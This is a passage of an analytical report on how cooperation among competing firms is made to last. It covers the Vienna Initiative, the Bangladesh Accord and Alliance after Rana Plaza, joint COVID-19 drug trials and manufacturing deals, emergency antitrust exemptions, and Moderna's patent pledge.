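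The forum still exists, but the restraint that defined the original agreement ended with the rescue programmes. The forum helped to coordinate the response of banks and regulators to the pandemic in 2020, and in May 2024 it met in Vilnius to discuss competition, loan quality, digital banking and green finance (Vienna Initiative, 2024).

### Restraint that is harder to see

The 2009 promises were unusually easy to check because banks already record their exposure as a sum of money. Officials could compare later figures with those from a fixed starting date and raise any shortfall at the next review. A bank that had withdrawn too much could also put the money back. Few kinds of restraint have all these advantages. If a firm promises not to develop a product, or to develop it slowly, as in proposals to pace AI development, its rivals may learn of a breach only when the product appears, when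 the firm already has a lead.

The IMF's money would be just as hard to replace. The banks wanted the rescue to succeed, and the lenders could make it depend on how the banks behaved. Without an outside party that pays for cooperation and inspects it, firms would have to rely on one another's word. That could still work if they were in something like a stag hunt and mainly needed reassurance that the others would cooperate, but a promise reassures rivals only if they can tell whether it is being kept.

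Firms could use a measurable proxy, such as spending or staff numbers, for conduct they cannot see. But when the banks haggled over Hungary, they gained leeway even on a measure as simple as money lent, by choosing the starting date and counting government bonds. A proxy would give firms more scope for such choices, and outsiders would be less likely to notice when it no longer matched what the firm was doing.

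## Clothing brands after the Rana Plaza collapse

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, which housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Within three months, foreign clothing brands had formed two separate five-year safety programmes. One group signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a contract with trade unions that the unions could enforce through arbitration. A smaller group, almost all North American, founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which the companies ran themselves. The Alliance closed in 2018, but brands have repeatedly renewed the Accord, and its successor included 300 brands in September 2026.

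Both programmes arose from the same disaster in the same industry, so comparing them is close to an experiment on whether a binding contract makes cooperation last, but not a true one because each brand chose which programme to join.

Cracks had appeared in the building the day before it fell. A bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but several thousand garment workers went in. Donaghey and Reinecke (2017) report that auditors had recently inspected two of the factories against a voluntary code of conduct. Their paper, *When industrial democracy meets corporate social responsibility*, compares the two programmes and draws on 69 interviews.

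Rival brands often buy from the same factory, so each has a reason to leave safety to the others. Suppose four brands share a building that needs $200,000 of repairs, and each would gain $80,000 from avoiding a disaster there. No brand would pay for the repairs alone. If all four split the bill, each pays $50,000 and comes out $30,000 ahead. But a brand that lets the other three pay gains the full $80,000.

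### What the brands signed

Unions and campaign groups had drafted a binding agreement before the collapse, but it needed at least four companies to take effect and did not get them. Gap, the American retailer, contributed to the text. In October 2012 it announced it would run its own programme instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign, one of the groups behind the draft.

The unions had much more success after the collapse. Two global federations, IndustriALL for garment workers and UNI for shop workers, signed the Accord in May 2013 with eight Bangladeshi unions. Forty brands signed at first, and 220 had signed by July 2015, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

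The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) gave brands and unions equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, with a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee appointed a chief inspector but could not interfere with inspections or reports. The inspector had to finish each report within two weeks of a visit and publish it within six.

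A brand that signed had to:

- make its suppliers carry out the inspector's repairs by fixed deadlines, and stop buying from any supplier that still refused after a warning;
- agree prices or other terms that let suppliers afford the repairs, for example by lending them the money;
- keep its orders from its main suppliers at their previous level or higher for two years, as long as this made commercial sense;
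- help to pay for the programme in proportion to its purchases in Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year.

The brands' promise to keep ordering gave factory owners more confidence to invest in repairs, since those who borrowed needed future sales to repay their loans.

Gap and Walmart led the companies that stayed out, and in July 2013 they launched the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. Its *Members Agreement* also provided for inspections of every member's factories, safety training and a common standard. The Alliance's board included four brand representatives, three outside experts and an independent chair. Until July 2015 it also included the president of the factory owners' main trade body, the Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association (BGMEA). Unions had only an advisory role.

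| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Brands | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 | 29 |
| Factories | About 1,600 | 714 at first, 654 at the end |
| Each brand's yearly payment | Up to $500,000 | Up to $1 million |
| Publication | Full inspection reports and repair plans | Monthly lists of factories, problems and repair progress |
| Factories cut off by September 2016 | 41 | 97 |
| Remedy if a brand broke its promises | Binding arbitration | Internal procedures only |

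The Alliance's dues were no lower than the Accord's. A brand that bought $500 million of clothes a year from Bangladesh owed the Alliance $1 million a year, or 0.2 percent of its purchases, and would have owed the Accord at most half as much. A member that resigned from the Alliance within two years owed its dues for all five years, which could come to $5 million, and a member that resigned later owed one extra year of dues. A company that stopped buying clothes from Bangladesh paid no exit fee.

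These payments covered the Alliance's own work. Under the agreement, members gave up all claims against one another and nobody else gained any rights, so neither a union nor an injured worker could sue a brand for breaking its safety promises. In a California lawsuit over its code of conduct for suppliers, Walmart had similarly argued that the code existed to protect its reputation and that the workers therefore had no standing to sue.

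The two programmes also influenced each other, which makes them harder to compare. They agreed on common building, fire and electrical standards and accepted each other's inspections of shared factories. In April 2014 the Alliance added a right for workers to refuse dangerous work, which the Accord had included from the start. But the Alliance's *Members Agreement Amendment 1* (2014) protected only workers who faced "an imminent and serious danger", while the Accord protected anyone who reasonably believed a building was unsafe. Donaghey and Reinecke think the Alliance would have been weaker without the Accord as a rival.

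### Taking a brand to arbitration

A union or brand with a complaint under the Accord first took it to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could appeal to arbitrators, whose decision was final. If a brand ignored the decision, the unions could ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce it, because a treaty, the New York Convention, obliges courts in most countries to recognise foreign arbitration awards. The unions therefore did not have to rely on Bangladeshi courts or labour inspectors.

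Alford (2013), in *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights (Part II)*, welcomed the commitment but criticised the drafting of the clause, which named neither an institution to run a case nor a place to hear it.

IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two global brands in July and October 2016. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases. Levine and Ambast (2020), in *The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations*, call them the first publicly known arbitrations under the Accord. The unions argued that the brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards on time, and had not agreed terms that let the suppliers pay for the work.

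The arbitrators planned a hearing for March 2018, but both brands settled first. According to IndustriALL's *Bangladesh Accord arbitration cases*, one settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018. IndustriALL reported that the January settlement was worth $2.3 million. Repairs at more than 150 factories were allotted $2 million, or about $13,000 each, and the rest went to a union fund for workers in global supply chains. The arbitrators formally closed both cases in July 2018, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Settlement of Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

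The $2.3 million was more than four times the maximum a brand could owe the Accord in a year. In the repeated game it works like the penalty on a defector, because a brand that saved money by neglecting its suppliers' repairs had to give some of it back. But the cases took more than a year to settle. The brands' names also stayed secret, so neither had to explain itself to its customers. Both cases settled, so no arbitrator ruled on how much a brand must spend to make repairs affordable.

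The unions were also well placed to enforce the contract. A brand that sues a rival over safety risks a lawsuit in return, so the two may prefer to overlook each other's failures. Unions have no suppliers whose safety they could be sued over, and their members work in the buildings. The Alliance's companies, like the chemical makers in Responsible Care, had only one another to hold them to their promises.

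### How many factories made repairs?

The Alliance reported better results than the Accord. According to its final report, summarised in RMG Bangladesh's *Alliance announces end of its tenure* (2018), 93 percent of faults had been corrected and 428 factories had finished all their repairs, about two-thirds of the 654 still active. In 2017, four years after the Accord began, repairs were close to completion at more than 400 of its factories, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. That is about a quarter of the Accord's roughly 1,600 factories, but the figure dates from more than a year before the Alliance's final count.

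The Alliance's rate looks better partly because it cut off more of its slow factories, which then no longer lowered the average. By September 2016 it had suspended 97 factories, about 14 percent of its original total, while the Accord had cut off 41, or fewer than 3 percent. By the end, the Alliance had removed 178 for lack of progress (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2018). New factories also kept joining the Accord as brands took on more suppliers, and Anner (2018), in *Binding Power*, gives this as one reason for the Accord's long delays.

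Cutting off a factory gives other owners a strong reason to make repairs. But the factory may then sell to buyers who never inspect it, and its workers may be no safer than before. Dropping a supplier was easier for Alliance brands, which had not promised to keep up their orders or make repairs affordable.

Anner found that Bangladeshi garment workers had made dramatic gains only in building safety, and credited the Accord with much of the improvement. However, the repair counts come mostly from the programmes themselves, and they measure the hazards factories removed rather than the injuries prevented.

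There is better evidence for one part of the Alliance's work, its enforcement of a Bangladeshi law that requires factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. The economist Laura Boudreau worked with the Alliance on a trial in 84 factories, in which the brands enforced this law in a randomly chosen group. Compliance rose and some measures of safety improved slightly, with no detectable harm to wages, employment or productivity. The gains were larger in factories that already had good managers. Brands can therefore change what suppliers do without a contract with unions, at least while they keep pressing them, but the trial did not test whether brands that sign such a contract keep pressing for longer.

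### Why did only one programme continue?

The Alliance had always described itself as temporary. Its agreement set a five-year term and made Bangladesh's government and factory owners ultimately responsible for safety, so its members broke no promise when they closed it in December 2018. They said they would hire a local company to monitor their suppliers from 2019, and UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that the brands would still require the same level of safety. Some cooperation may therefore have continued, but the members' agreement, with its dues and exit fees, had ended.

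The Accord's brands and unions instead negotiated a series of new contracts.

| Agreement | Term | Brands |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 Accord | Five years | 40 at first, 220 by July 2015 |
| 2018 Transition Accord | Three years | More than 190 |
| 2021 International Accord | Until a new agreement in November 2023 | 91 at first, more than 175 within a year |
| 2023 International Accord | Three years, then three more automatically | 300 in September 2026 |

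The 2018 and 2021 agreements each started with fewer signatories than had belonged to the previous agreement. Each time, a brand could leave without breaking a contract by not signing again. The automatic extension in the 2023 agreement removes one such chance to leave.

The agreement came closest to lapsing in 2021. The 2018 contract had required the brands to hand inspections to a national body, the RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Unions, brands and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on its board. The council could have kept inspecting without a contract between brands and unions, but the brands would then have had no obligation to pay for it or to stop buying from unsafe factories.

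The unions threatened to leave the council unless the brands signed another binding agreement, according to Eastern Eye's *Retailers, unions agree to extend Bangladesh workers safety accord by 3 months*. The factory owners cared more about terms that as many brands as possible would accept. After extending the accord by three months, the brands and unions announced a new agreement on 25 August 2021, which kept the route to arbitration. The unions' threat probably helped, because the council would have lost much of its credibility with customers abroad if the unions had left.

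The 2021 agreement also committed the brands to consider programmes in other countries. They chose Pakistan, where a fire at the Ali Enterprises textile factory in Karachi had killed more than 250 workers in 2012, and started a programme there in January 2023. Singsit (2026) reports in *Pakistan Accord in ‘current form’ gets brand backing through 2029* that more than 100 brands renewed it from January 2026, with an automatic extension through 2029. The 2013 contract did not require the brands to start or renew the Pakistan programme, so these decisions are some of the best evidence that the cooperation survived in substance.

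The International Accord reported in September 2026 that the 300 brands now buy about $26 billion of goods a year from Bangladesh and Pakistan, and that their suppliers there include more than 2,000 factories with over 3.4 million workers. The Bangladesh agreement expires on 31 December 2026. In April the brands and unions were preparing to negotiate its renewal, and the International Accord's *Annual Fee* schedule for 2027 is still subject to that renewal.

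Hundreds of factories also have yet to fix every hazard that inspectors found, according to the International Accord's *13 Years after Rana Plaza* (2026). Some have had years to do so, although others joined recently.

### The factory owners' objections

Factory owners had to pay for repairs that foreign buyers demanded, under an agreement they had no part in negotiating. The Accord required brands to make the repairs affordable, but two brands faced arbitration for allegedly neglecting this duty, and owners could not bring such cases themselves. The extra costs do not seem to have driven buyers away. Bangladesh's garment exports rose from $21.5 billion in 2012–13 to $26.5 billion in 2015, although they might have grown faster without the repair bills.

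Many Bangladeshis also objected to foreign companies and unions deciding which factories could stay in business. Donaghey and Reinecke reply that the state had consistently failed to protect workers, and that leaving the owners out made it harder for them to obstruct inspections. The Alliance did give the owners a board seat, but the BGMEA's president resigned in July 2015 over differences with the brands.

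The council created in 2020 met much of this objection by giving owners a third of the votes. Labour groups now see the owners' influence as the problem. In April 2025 several warned that factory safety risked "backsliding into disaster" (Chua, Yahoo News, 2025). A year later one of them, the Maquila Solidarity Network, called on brands to keep employers from interfering in inspections, training and workers' complaints (*Thirteen years after Rana Plaza disaster*, 2026).

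The group also wants inspectors to cover spinning mills and dyeing and washing plants, and to check for dangerous heat. The Accord ran a pilot on heat in September and October 2026, so its work is still expanding in some areas, though critics worry about its independence.

### Did the contract make the difference?

The brands in the two programmes differed before either programme began. Gap had turned down a binding agreement six months before the collapse, and the companies that joined Gap in the Alliance had also refused the Accord's legal terms. Brands willing to sign a contract with unions may care more about safety, or face more pressure from customers and unions at home, so they might have kept cooperating under a voluntary programme too.

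The Accord's first signatories included the American brand Calvin Klein, and later ones came from North America and Asia as well as Europe, so the difference was not simply between Europe and America. The two arbitration cases also weaken the idea that the Accord's brands were all unusually committed, since the unions accused both defendants of neglecting their main duties, and both brands settled.

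The promises were legally enforceable only until the contract expired, so legal force cannot explain why brands signed again in 2018, 2021 and 2023. They probably did so partly because the unions were parties to the agreement and had their own reasons to demand another, as they did in 2021. The Alliance's members, by contrast, could close their programme without asking anyone outside it.

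## Drug trials, data and production shared during COVID-19

Most cooperation that rival companies began during COVID-19 stopped as the pandemic eased. The drug makers usually had a shared task, such as testing treatments or filling vials, and little reason to continue once it was done. The clothing brands, by contrast, had a contract that came up for renewal and unions that pressed them to renew it. The longest-lasting result of the COVID-19 cooperation was an international network of hospitals that grew out of joint American drug trials, but both of the network's drug trials stopped in 2025 after the United States cut research funding.

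### Several companies' drugs in one trial

When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020, doctors had no effective treatment. Researchers started hundreds of studies, but most were too small to show whether a drug worked. On 17 April the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched a partnership called Accelerating COVID-19 Therapeutic Interventions and Vaccines (ACTIV) to coordinate this research. GovCIO Media's *NIH Launches Private-Public Coalition for COVID-19 Therapies, Vaccines* lists 16 companies among the first members, along with American and European regulators. *Overview of ACTIV trial-specific lessons learned* (Draghia-Akli, Read and Hughes, 2024) counts more than thirty organisations in all.

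Working groups of company, government and university scientists reviewed more than 800 possible treatments and chose 37 to test. They tested these in 11 "master protocols", which enrolled more than 26,000 patients, according to *Preparing better* (Adam, Buchman and colleagues, 2024). A master protocol is a single set of rules for testing several drugs at the same hospitals. When one drug fails, researchers can replace it without designing a new trial.

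Drugs tested at the same time can also share a placebo group. If three drugs each need 500 treated patients and 500 on a placebo, separate trials need 3,000 patients, while a shared trial needs only 2,000. This reduction mattered in 2020, when many small trials had already stretched hospital staff and delayed ACTIV's trials.

One ACTIV trial of hospitalized patients tested drugs from companies that would have competed to sell them. NIH's *COVID-19 Therapeutics Prioritized for Testing in Clinical Trials*, last reviewed in October 2023, lists the outcomes.

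| Company | Drug | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly, with AbCellera | One antibody | Stopped because it did not work |
| GlaxoSmithKline and Vir | One antibody | Stopped after a review of early data |
| Brii Biosciences | Two antibodies | Stopped because they did not work |
| Molecular Partners, with Novartis | An engineered protein | Stopped because it did not work |
| AstraZeneca | Two antibodies | Completed, with fewer deaths among treated patients |
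| Pfizer | An antiviral | Closed at the company's request |

Many of the companies that took part donated their drugs, and they risked an unflattering comparison. In another ACTIV trial, drugs from Johnson & Johnson and Bristol Myers Squibb reduced deaths but did not significantly shorten recovery, while AbbVie's drug failed. A medical journal published all three results.

Companies also shared laboratory data. NIH set up a public website that showed how well treatments worked against new variants of the virus. Its staff relied on published papers at first, but companies later sent in their own results before publication. Adam and colleagues report that a large share of the data eventually arrived this way. By sharing its results, a company might reveal to rivals that its antibody no longer worked.

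These accounts come from people who ran ACTIV, including employees of Johnson & Johnson and Teva, so they are likely to be generous. Even so, they describe disagreements between partners over priorities, which meant more animals in each laboratory study and slower testing. Adam and colleagues also think three master protocols would have been enough.

Joining was fairly safe for a company. NIH supplied its existing networks of more than 620 trial sites, and a company could still withdraw its drug. Pfizer ended enrolment for its antiviral, and AstraZeneca did the same for its antibodies in a separate trial of patients outside hospital. NIH's list does not include their reasons, which may have been sound medical or commercial ones.

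In repeated-game terms, public money and public hospitals raised the reward for cooperating (R), and the right to withdraw limited what a company could lose. But the reward depended on having enough patients. Vaccines and milder variants reduced hospital admissions, and the hospital trials began to close in early 2022. ACTIV's trials of treatments for people at home continued into 2024, several months after the American public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023 (Adam, Dunsmore and colleagues (2024), in *The future is now*). ACTIV's trials closed mostly because researchers had answered their questions or could not find enough patients.

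### The industry's own trial

Drug companies also organised a joint trial themselves, called I-SPY COVID, which began on 31 July 2020. The COVID R&D Alliance, a group of more than 20 companies, helped to choose the first drugs. AbbVie and Takeda were among the members that took part, according to BioCentury's *I-SPY COVID brings new set of targets to master protocols*. A separate organisation, Quantum Leap Healthcare Collaborative, ran the trial, so no company was in charge of testing its rivals' products.

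The trial enrolled critically ill patients who needed a ventilator or high-flow oxygen. It was designed to pick out only very effective drugs, such as one that would cut recovery time by about half. Quantum Leap dropped one of the first candidates, Amgen's existing psoriasis drug Otezla, when it showed too little promise (American Pharmaceutical Review's *QLHC Concludes Apremilast Not Likely to Reduce Time to COVID Recovery, Mortality*). None of the first seven treatments met the target, and the trial's monitors stopped one combination because it might be harming patients, according to *Report of the first seven agents in the I-SPY COVID trial*.

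A company gives up less by sharing a trial of this kind than by sharing its main product. Amgen could still sell Otezla for psoriasis after the drug failed against COVID-19. The trial's funders did, however, include Amgen, Johnson & Johnson, Pfizer, Roche and Takeda.

In March 2026, the hospital Montefiore Einstein listed the I-SPY COVID trial as active but no longer recruiting, with completion expected in July 2030 (*I-SPY COVID-19 TRIAL*). The trial formally continues, but companies can no longer test new drugs together in it because it enrols no new patients.

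### The World Health Organization's technology pool

In May 2020 WHO, Costa Rica and other partners opened the COVID-19 Technology Access Pool (C-TAP), through which companies and researchers could share patents, data and manufacturing knowledge. Taking part required much more of a vaccine maker than a joint trial did. A company that shared its methods would help new competitors make the same product but would get little in return, since the other leading vaccine makers were not contributing. None of the companies with the best-selling vaccines joined.

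C-TAP eventually secured six licences covering 15 technologies, including research tools, diagnostic tests and vaccines, according to MyJoyOnline's *WHO introduces Health Technology Access Pool*. All the licences were non-exclusive and open to manufacturers worldwide. They were useful, but very few of the companies competing to supply COVID-19 products contributed.

WHO replaced the pool with the Health Technology Access Programme, which also works on diseases outside emergencies. According to WHO, the programme helps manufacturers in poorer countries make rapid tests under sublicence from the South Korean company SD Biosensor. It also supports 15 manufacturers that are learning to make mRNA products, which include the vaccines that Pfizer and Moderna sold during the pandemic. It plans joint research on diseases such as dengue and influenza, so that the factories have regular work and can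 switch to a new vaccine in an emergency. WHO has also formed partnerships with a public research institute in India and the University of Cape Town in South Africa, partly to link developers of new technology with manufacturers.

The programme has a better chance of lasting than C-TAP did because it relies on public money, mainly from Belgium, the European Union and Spain, rather than on leading companies giving away their most profitable technology. The manufacturers learning together may compete one day, but the programme mostly transfers technology to new producers, which is not cooperation among established rivals.

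### Making another company's vaccine

Rival companies also made vaccines for one another. Merck and Sanofi had both failed in their first attempts at a COVID-19 vaccine and had capacity to spare. Merck agreed to help produce Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and Sanofi agreed to help with the one that Pfizer sold with BioNTech, a German company. Novartis helped fill vials for Pfizer and worked on mRNA for CureVac, another German company.

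Manufacturers had little reason to defect from these deals, because one without a vaccine of its own lost no sales by making a rival's, and its plant earned money it would not otherwise have earned. The deals were contracts for a service that had value only while the vaccine's owner needed more doses than it could make.

A fall in demand creates a different problem. Suppose a company spends $100 million to convert a plant and earns $2 on each dose, so it needs orders for 50 million doses to break even. If the vaccine's owner then wants only 20 million, the manufacturer loses $60 million unless the contract makes the owner pay. Both companies wanted as many doses as possible when they signed, but now each wants the other to bear the loss.

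*Pharma Partnerships for Covid-19 Vaccine*, an April 2021 article on the corporate law blog The Race to the Bottom, predicted that the vaccine partnerships between drug companies were unlikely to last. It quoted Arti Rai of Duke University, who knew of no earlier case in which companies had contracted for manufacturing capacity that they might never use again. Other specialists disagreed, including a partner at the law firm McCarter & English, who expected more large manufacturing partnerships now that companies had seen the benefits.

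Merck's partnership with Johnson & Johnson ended in a dispute, which supports the pessimists' view that cooperation does not outlast the emergency. But the product they shared did not last either. American regulators restricted the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in May 2022 because of a rare clotting disorder, and the company gave up its authorisation the following year, leaving nothing for a rival to make.

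Ending a partnership between drug companies is often difficult. Alshareef, Dietlmeier and Urmetzer (2024), in *Coopetition For The Greater Good*, interviewed people in the industry and found that legal pressure and wariness between competitors lasted into the final stage of a partnership. The study covers partnerships in general, not the Merck case specifically. But it suggests that companies should decide how a joint project will end before they start it, which is hard to do in a few weeks during a pandemic.

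### Temporary protection from antitrust law

Several governments temporarily let competitors plan production together. The European Commission, which enforces competition law across the European Union, published a framework on 8 April 2020 for judging such cooperation during the pandemic. It also offered "comfort letters", in which it told companies that a particular plan raised no legal concerns.

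The European Commission sent its first COVID-19 comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of drug manufacturers, two days after the association asked for it. Hospitals were short of sedatives, painkillers, muscle relaxants and antibiotics for patients on ventilators. Without coordination, manufacturers might all have switched to the same few drugs and left the others scarce. The *Comfort letter* (2020) allowed companies to forecast demand together, supply one another with ingredients and agree which plants should make which medicines.

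The Commission attached these conditions:

- Any drug manufacturer could join.
- The companies had to keep minutes of every meeting and give the Commission copies of their agreements.
- The association or an outside firm would collect confidential figures, and the companies would see only the totals.
- The companies could not discuss prices or raise them by more than their costs justified.
- The cooperation would end once the risk of shortages had passed, including any from a second wave of infections.

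The last condition set no end date, so the companies did not know in advance when their cooperation would have to stop. It let the Commission decide when the danger was over.

A second letter, in March 2021, covered an event at which vaccine companies looked for partners with spare capacity. The European Commission applied the same principles to another such event later that year. It withdrew the framework on 3 October 2022, saying that the exceptional circumstances had passed. Companies can still ask for informal guidance under a revised notice adopted the same day.

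According to the European Commission's *Antitrust rules and coronavirus*, the activities under both letters have also ended. The withdrawal probably did not cause this, since the manufacturers planned to stop when the shortages did and the matchmaking events were meant to be short. Both the protection and the cooperation ended because hospitals and governments could obtain what they needed.

Britain suspended parts of its competition law for supermarkets. *Crisis cartels*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, explains that grocers could agree limits on how much each customer bought, coordinate the range of goods on sale and share information about stocks and deliveries. Ferry companies serving the Isle of Wight could also coordinate timetables and staffing. These measures were temporary, and most of the cooperation would have had little value to the companies afterwards. A supermarket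 with full shelves, for example, has no reason to keep a joint limit on purchases, because it wants customers to buy more.

Other countries allowed different kinds of cooperation. Norway let transport companies coordinate essential services. Brazil let large food and drink suppliers, including Coca-Cola, Nestlé and PepsiCo, jointly offer small shops discounts and more time to pay. The Brazilian plan was unusual because it addressed a fall in demand rather than a shortage, and competitors are often tempted to protect prices when demand falls.

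In the United States, a company could get the government's opinion on a proposed collaboration in seven days instead of several months, according to *Competitors collaborate to take on COVID-19*, a 2020 review by the law firm White & Case. The health secretary also gained the power to open negotiations among direct competitors, whose agreements would be immune from antitrust rules.

The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and emergencies. Like the certificates of the Second World War, it protects companies only for what they do under such an agreement. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used the act to set up a five-year agreement for makers and distributors of medical supplies. Its term ran to August 2025, more than two years after the public health emergency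 ended.

The agreement's term was much longer than that of the protection the European Commission gave. But the agreement let companies plan together only when the government asked them to, and after the shortages the government had little reason to ask.

The effect of all this is uncertain. In July 2020 the trade publication Global Competition Review surveyed competition lawyers, including in-house lawyers. Oxera reports that 37 percent had seen more collaboration between competitors and 63 percent had seen no change. The most common form of increased collaboration was pooling resources. Lawyers may have been reluctant to report collaboration that could be illegal, and the survey came only a few months into the pandemic.

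### What managers recalled afterwards

Most companies that cooperated during the pandemic never asked for a waiver or joined a formal programme, and the main evidence of what they did comes from interviews. For *Coopetition during the pandemic* (Witek-Crabb and Lichtarski, 2024), researchers interviewed an owner or senior manager at each of 18 large and medium-sized Polish companies in 2022, for about an hour each. The companies' industries ranged from funerals to solar power.

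Most of the companies kept their earlier level of cooperation with competitors or increased it. They mainly exchanged information, lobbied the government together and took on work for one another. The head of a leather goods and clothing company said it had openly compared results with rivals during the first six months. The company also helped form an association of more than 150 Polish companies to negotiate with the government and landlords.

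Cooperation that exposed a company to more risk was harder to arrange. One drug manufacturer had more orders than its staff could handle, so it asked a competitor with too little work to lend it employees for three to six months. The competitor refused because it feared losing them for good. The manufacturer was already outsourcing some production to competitors it trusted, so the obstacle was its relationship with this competitor and what the competitor stood to lose.

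A few companies became more aggressive. One manager in the loyalty card business saw rivals watching and copying one another much more closely because they feared missing something.

Many of the companies went back to their old habits after the pandemic. The head of the leather goods company said "it really changed back" once the first months had passed, although the rivals still talked to one another. A manager at a financial company also thought things had returned to how they were before. Three others said the experience had made them more open with competitors or led them to look for more joint projects.

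The most secure cooperation had begun before the crisis. An organic food company, for example, sold 7,000 products, only 700 of them under its own brands. The company and its competitors distributed each other's goods, which earned money every day.

The study does not report how many companies reverted, and its sample of 18 is too small for a count to mean much. Few of the companies competed directly with one another, so the researchers heard only one side of each relationship, and a manager may remember being more generous than a rival would confirm. The team held the interviews in 2022, when the after-effects of the pandemic were still recent, for a different project, on contradictions in company strategy. Witek-Crabb and Lichtarski add that low social trust in Poland may have affected the results.

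Crick, Crick and Chaudhry (2023), in *Staying alive*, interviewed the owners of 40 restaurants in one Canadian city about the three years from before the pandemic until most countries had ended their lockdowns. Working with competitors helped the owners stay in business, keep family members employed and support other local firms. Over time the owners learned which rivals to work with and how far to cooperate. They formed what the researchers call psychological contracts, or unwritten expectations of what each side owed the other.

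In the repeated game, this would raise an owner's confidence that a partner will cooperate. But the study ends with the lockdowns, so it cannot show whether the restaurants kept helping one another. The restaurants also served different cuisines, and some may have competed only loosely. The owners were recalling their own decisions, and people whose restaurants survived may give too much credit to the help they received.

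### The trial network that outlived the pandemic

In 2022, ACTIV combined the hospital networks from three of its joint trials, including the one in the table, into a standing network called STRIVE (Strategies and Treatments for Respiratory Infections and Viral Emergencies). The network covers more than 300 sites in 40 countries, and 61 percent of the sites are in low- and middle-income countries.

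ACTIV lost months in 2020 preparing sites during the emergency. STRIVE was meant to avoid this by keeping hospitals, statisticians and a common protocol ready between pandemics. CHIP's *STRIVE Trial 1 and 2*, an outline by a Danish research centre, describes the aim as having the infrastructure in place beforehand. GloPID-R's *STRIVE*, a profile by an alliance of research funders, calls it a "warm-base" network, which runs ordinary studies between emergencies so that its staff keep their skills. Its members also meet every year and have a plan for switching to emergency work. Adam and colleagues expected the time needed to start a new trial to fall from two or three months to a few weeks.

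STRIVE needed money to stay ready. Its first two trials used funds left over from Operation Warp Speed, the American government's pandemic vaccine and drug programme. One tested ensitrelvir, an antiviral from the Japanese company Shionogi. The other tested whether Bristol Myers Squibb's abatacept, one of the successful drugs in the earlier ACTIV trial, helped patients already taking a similar treatment. Each trial was to enrol 1,500 patients.

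In March 2025 NIH told its grant managers that COVID-19 was among the subjects it no longer supported. The health department told the journal Nature, in a statement that Scientific American also published, that the pandemic was over and it would stop spending money on it. Some researchers received notices that their grants were "no longer necessary" for the same reason, according to Science News' *Clinical trials face uncertain futures amid Trump cuts*. Both STRIVE trials went on hold on 8 April 2025, according to *Strive*, a page by ANRS MIE, the French infectious disease research agency that coordinates some of the sites.

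The ensitrelvir trial had treated 589 patients, about two-fifths of its target. Baker, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Ensitrelvir for the Treatment of Hospitalized Adults With COVID-19*, found that the drug did not improve their recovery. The trial registry now lists the study as terminated (ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Strategies and Treatments for Respiratory Infections & Viral Emergencies (STRIVE)*). The cut may not be the only reason the trial missed its target, because it had been recruiting since 2023 and COVID-19 was putting fewer people in hospital.

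The network survived the cut. In January 2026 ANRS MIE still listed the network's nine coordinating centres. It also described a study, led by a French researcher, that would cover respiratory infections in people with weak immune systems at about fifty sites. Researchers had been preparing two more trials, one on dengue. STRIVE therefore has work beyond COVID-19, but it remains exposed to decisions by the one government that had paid for most of its research.

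STRIVE is also a weaker example of cooperation between rivals than ACTIV was. Its hospitals have tested one company's drug at a time, and neither Shionogi nor Bristol Myers Squibb had to share anything with a competitor. The network could still test rival drugs together in a future emergency if the companies agreed.

Much of what made ACTIV possible existed before the pandemic. Some of STRIVE's researchers had worked together on HIV and influenza for up to 30 years. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a non-profit that brings companies and public scientists together, coordinated ACTIV and had already run similar partnerships outside emergencies. One of them, Lung-MAP, tests lung cancer drugs under a master protocol and was about five years old when COVID-19 arrived. Companies have a continuing reason to join such a trial, because there are always new lung cancer patients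 to enrol and a lasting market for any drug that works.

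## Patent pledges made during COVID-19

Moderna published its patent pledge in October 2020 and withdrew most of it 17 months later. Judges in England and Germany have since ruled that the pledge gave Moderna's rivals permission to use its patents, and that Moderna could end that permission when it chose.

### What Moderna promised

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for cells to build a protein, in this case one from the coronavirus. On 8 October 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had been authorised in Europe or the United States, Moderna wrote that rival vaccines in development might use technology it had patented. It promised that, "while the pandemic continues", it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against any company making a vaccine to fight the disease. It also offered licences on request for the period after the pandemic,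 without naming a price.

Contreras (2020), in *Deconstructing Moderna’s COVID-19 Patent Pledge*, asked why a private company would give up such valuable rights. Moderna cited a "special obligation" to help end the pandemic. *Moderna Won’t Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic* (Bloomberg Law, 2020) reports that the company's president, Stephen Hoge, also said investors had begun to notice that its patents might cover other companies' vaccines. The pledge could therefore both reassure rivals and advertise the reach of Moderna's patents.

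On the same day, the medical charity Doctors Without Borders (2020) objected that patents were not enough, because manufacturers also needed know-how and technology. Moderna had not offered to teach anyone how to make its vaccine.

Pfizer and its partner BioNTech were the rivals with most to gain, as they were already far along with their own mRNA vaccine. They had agreed in July to supply Britain with 30 million doses, and Pfizer signed further British supply contracts four days after the pledge. The two companies later accepted in court that the pledge had not influenced them.

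### The revision and the lawsuits

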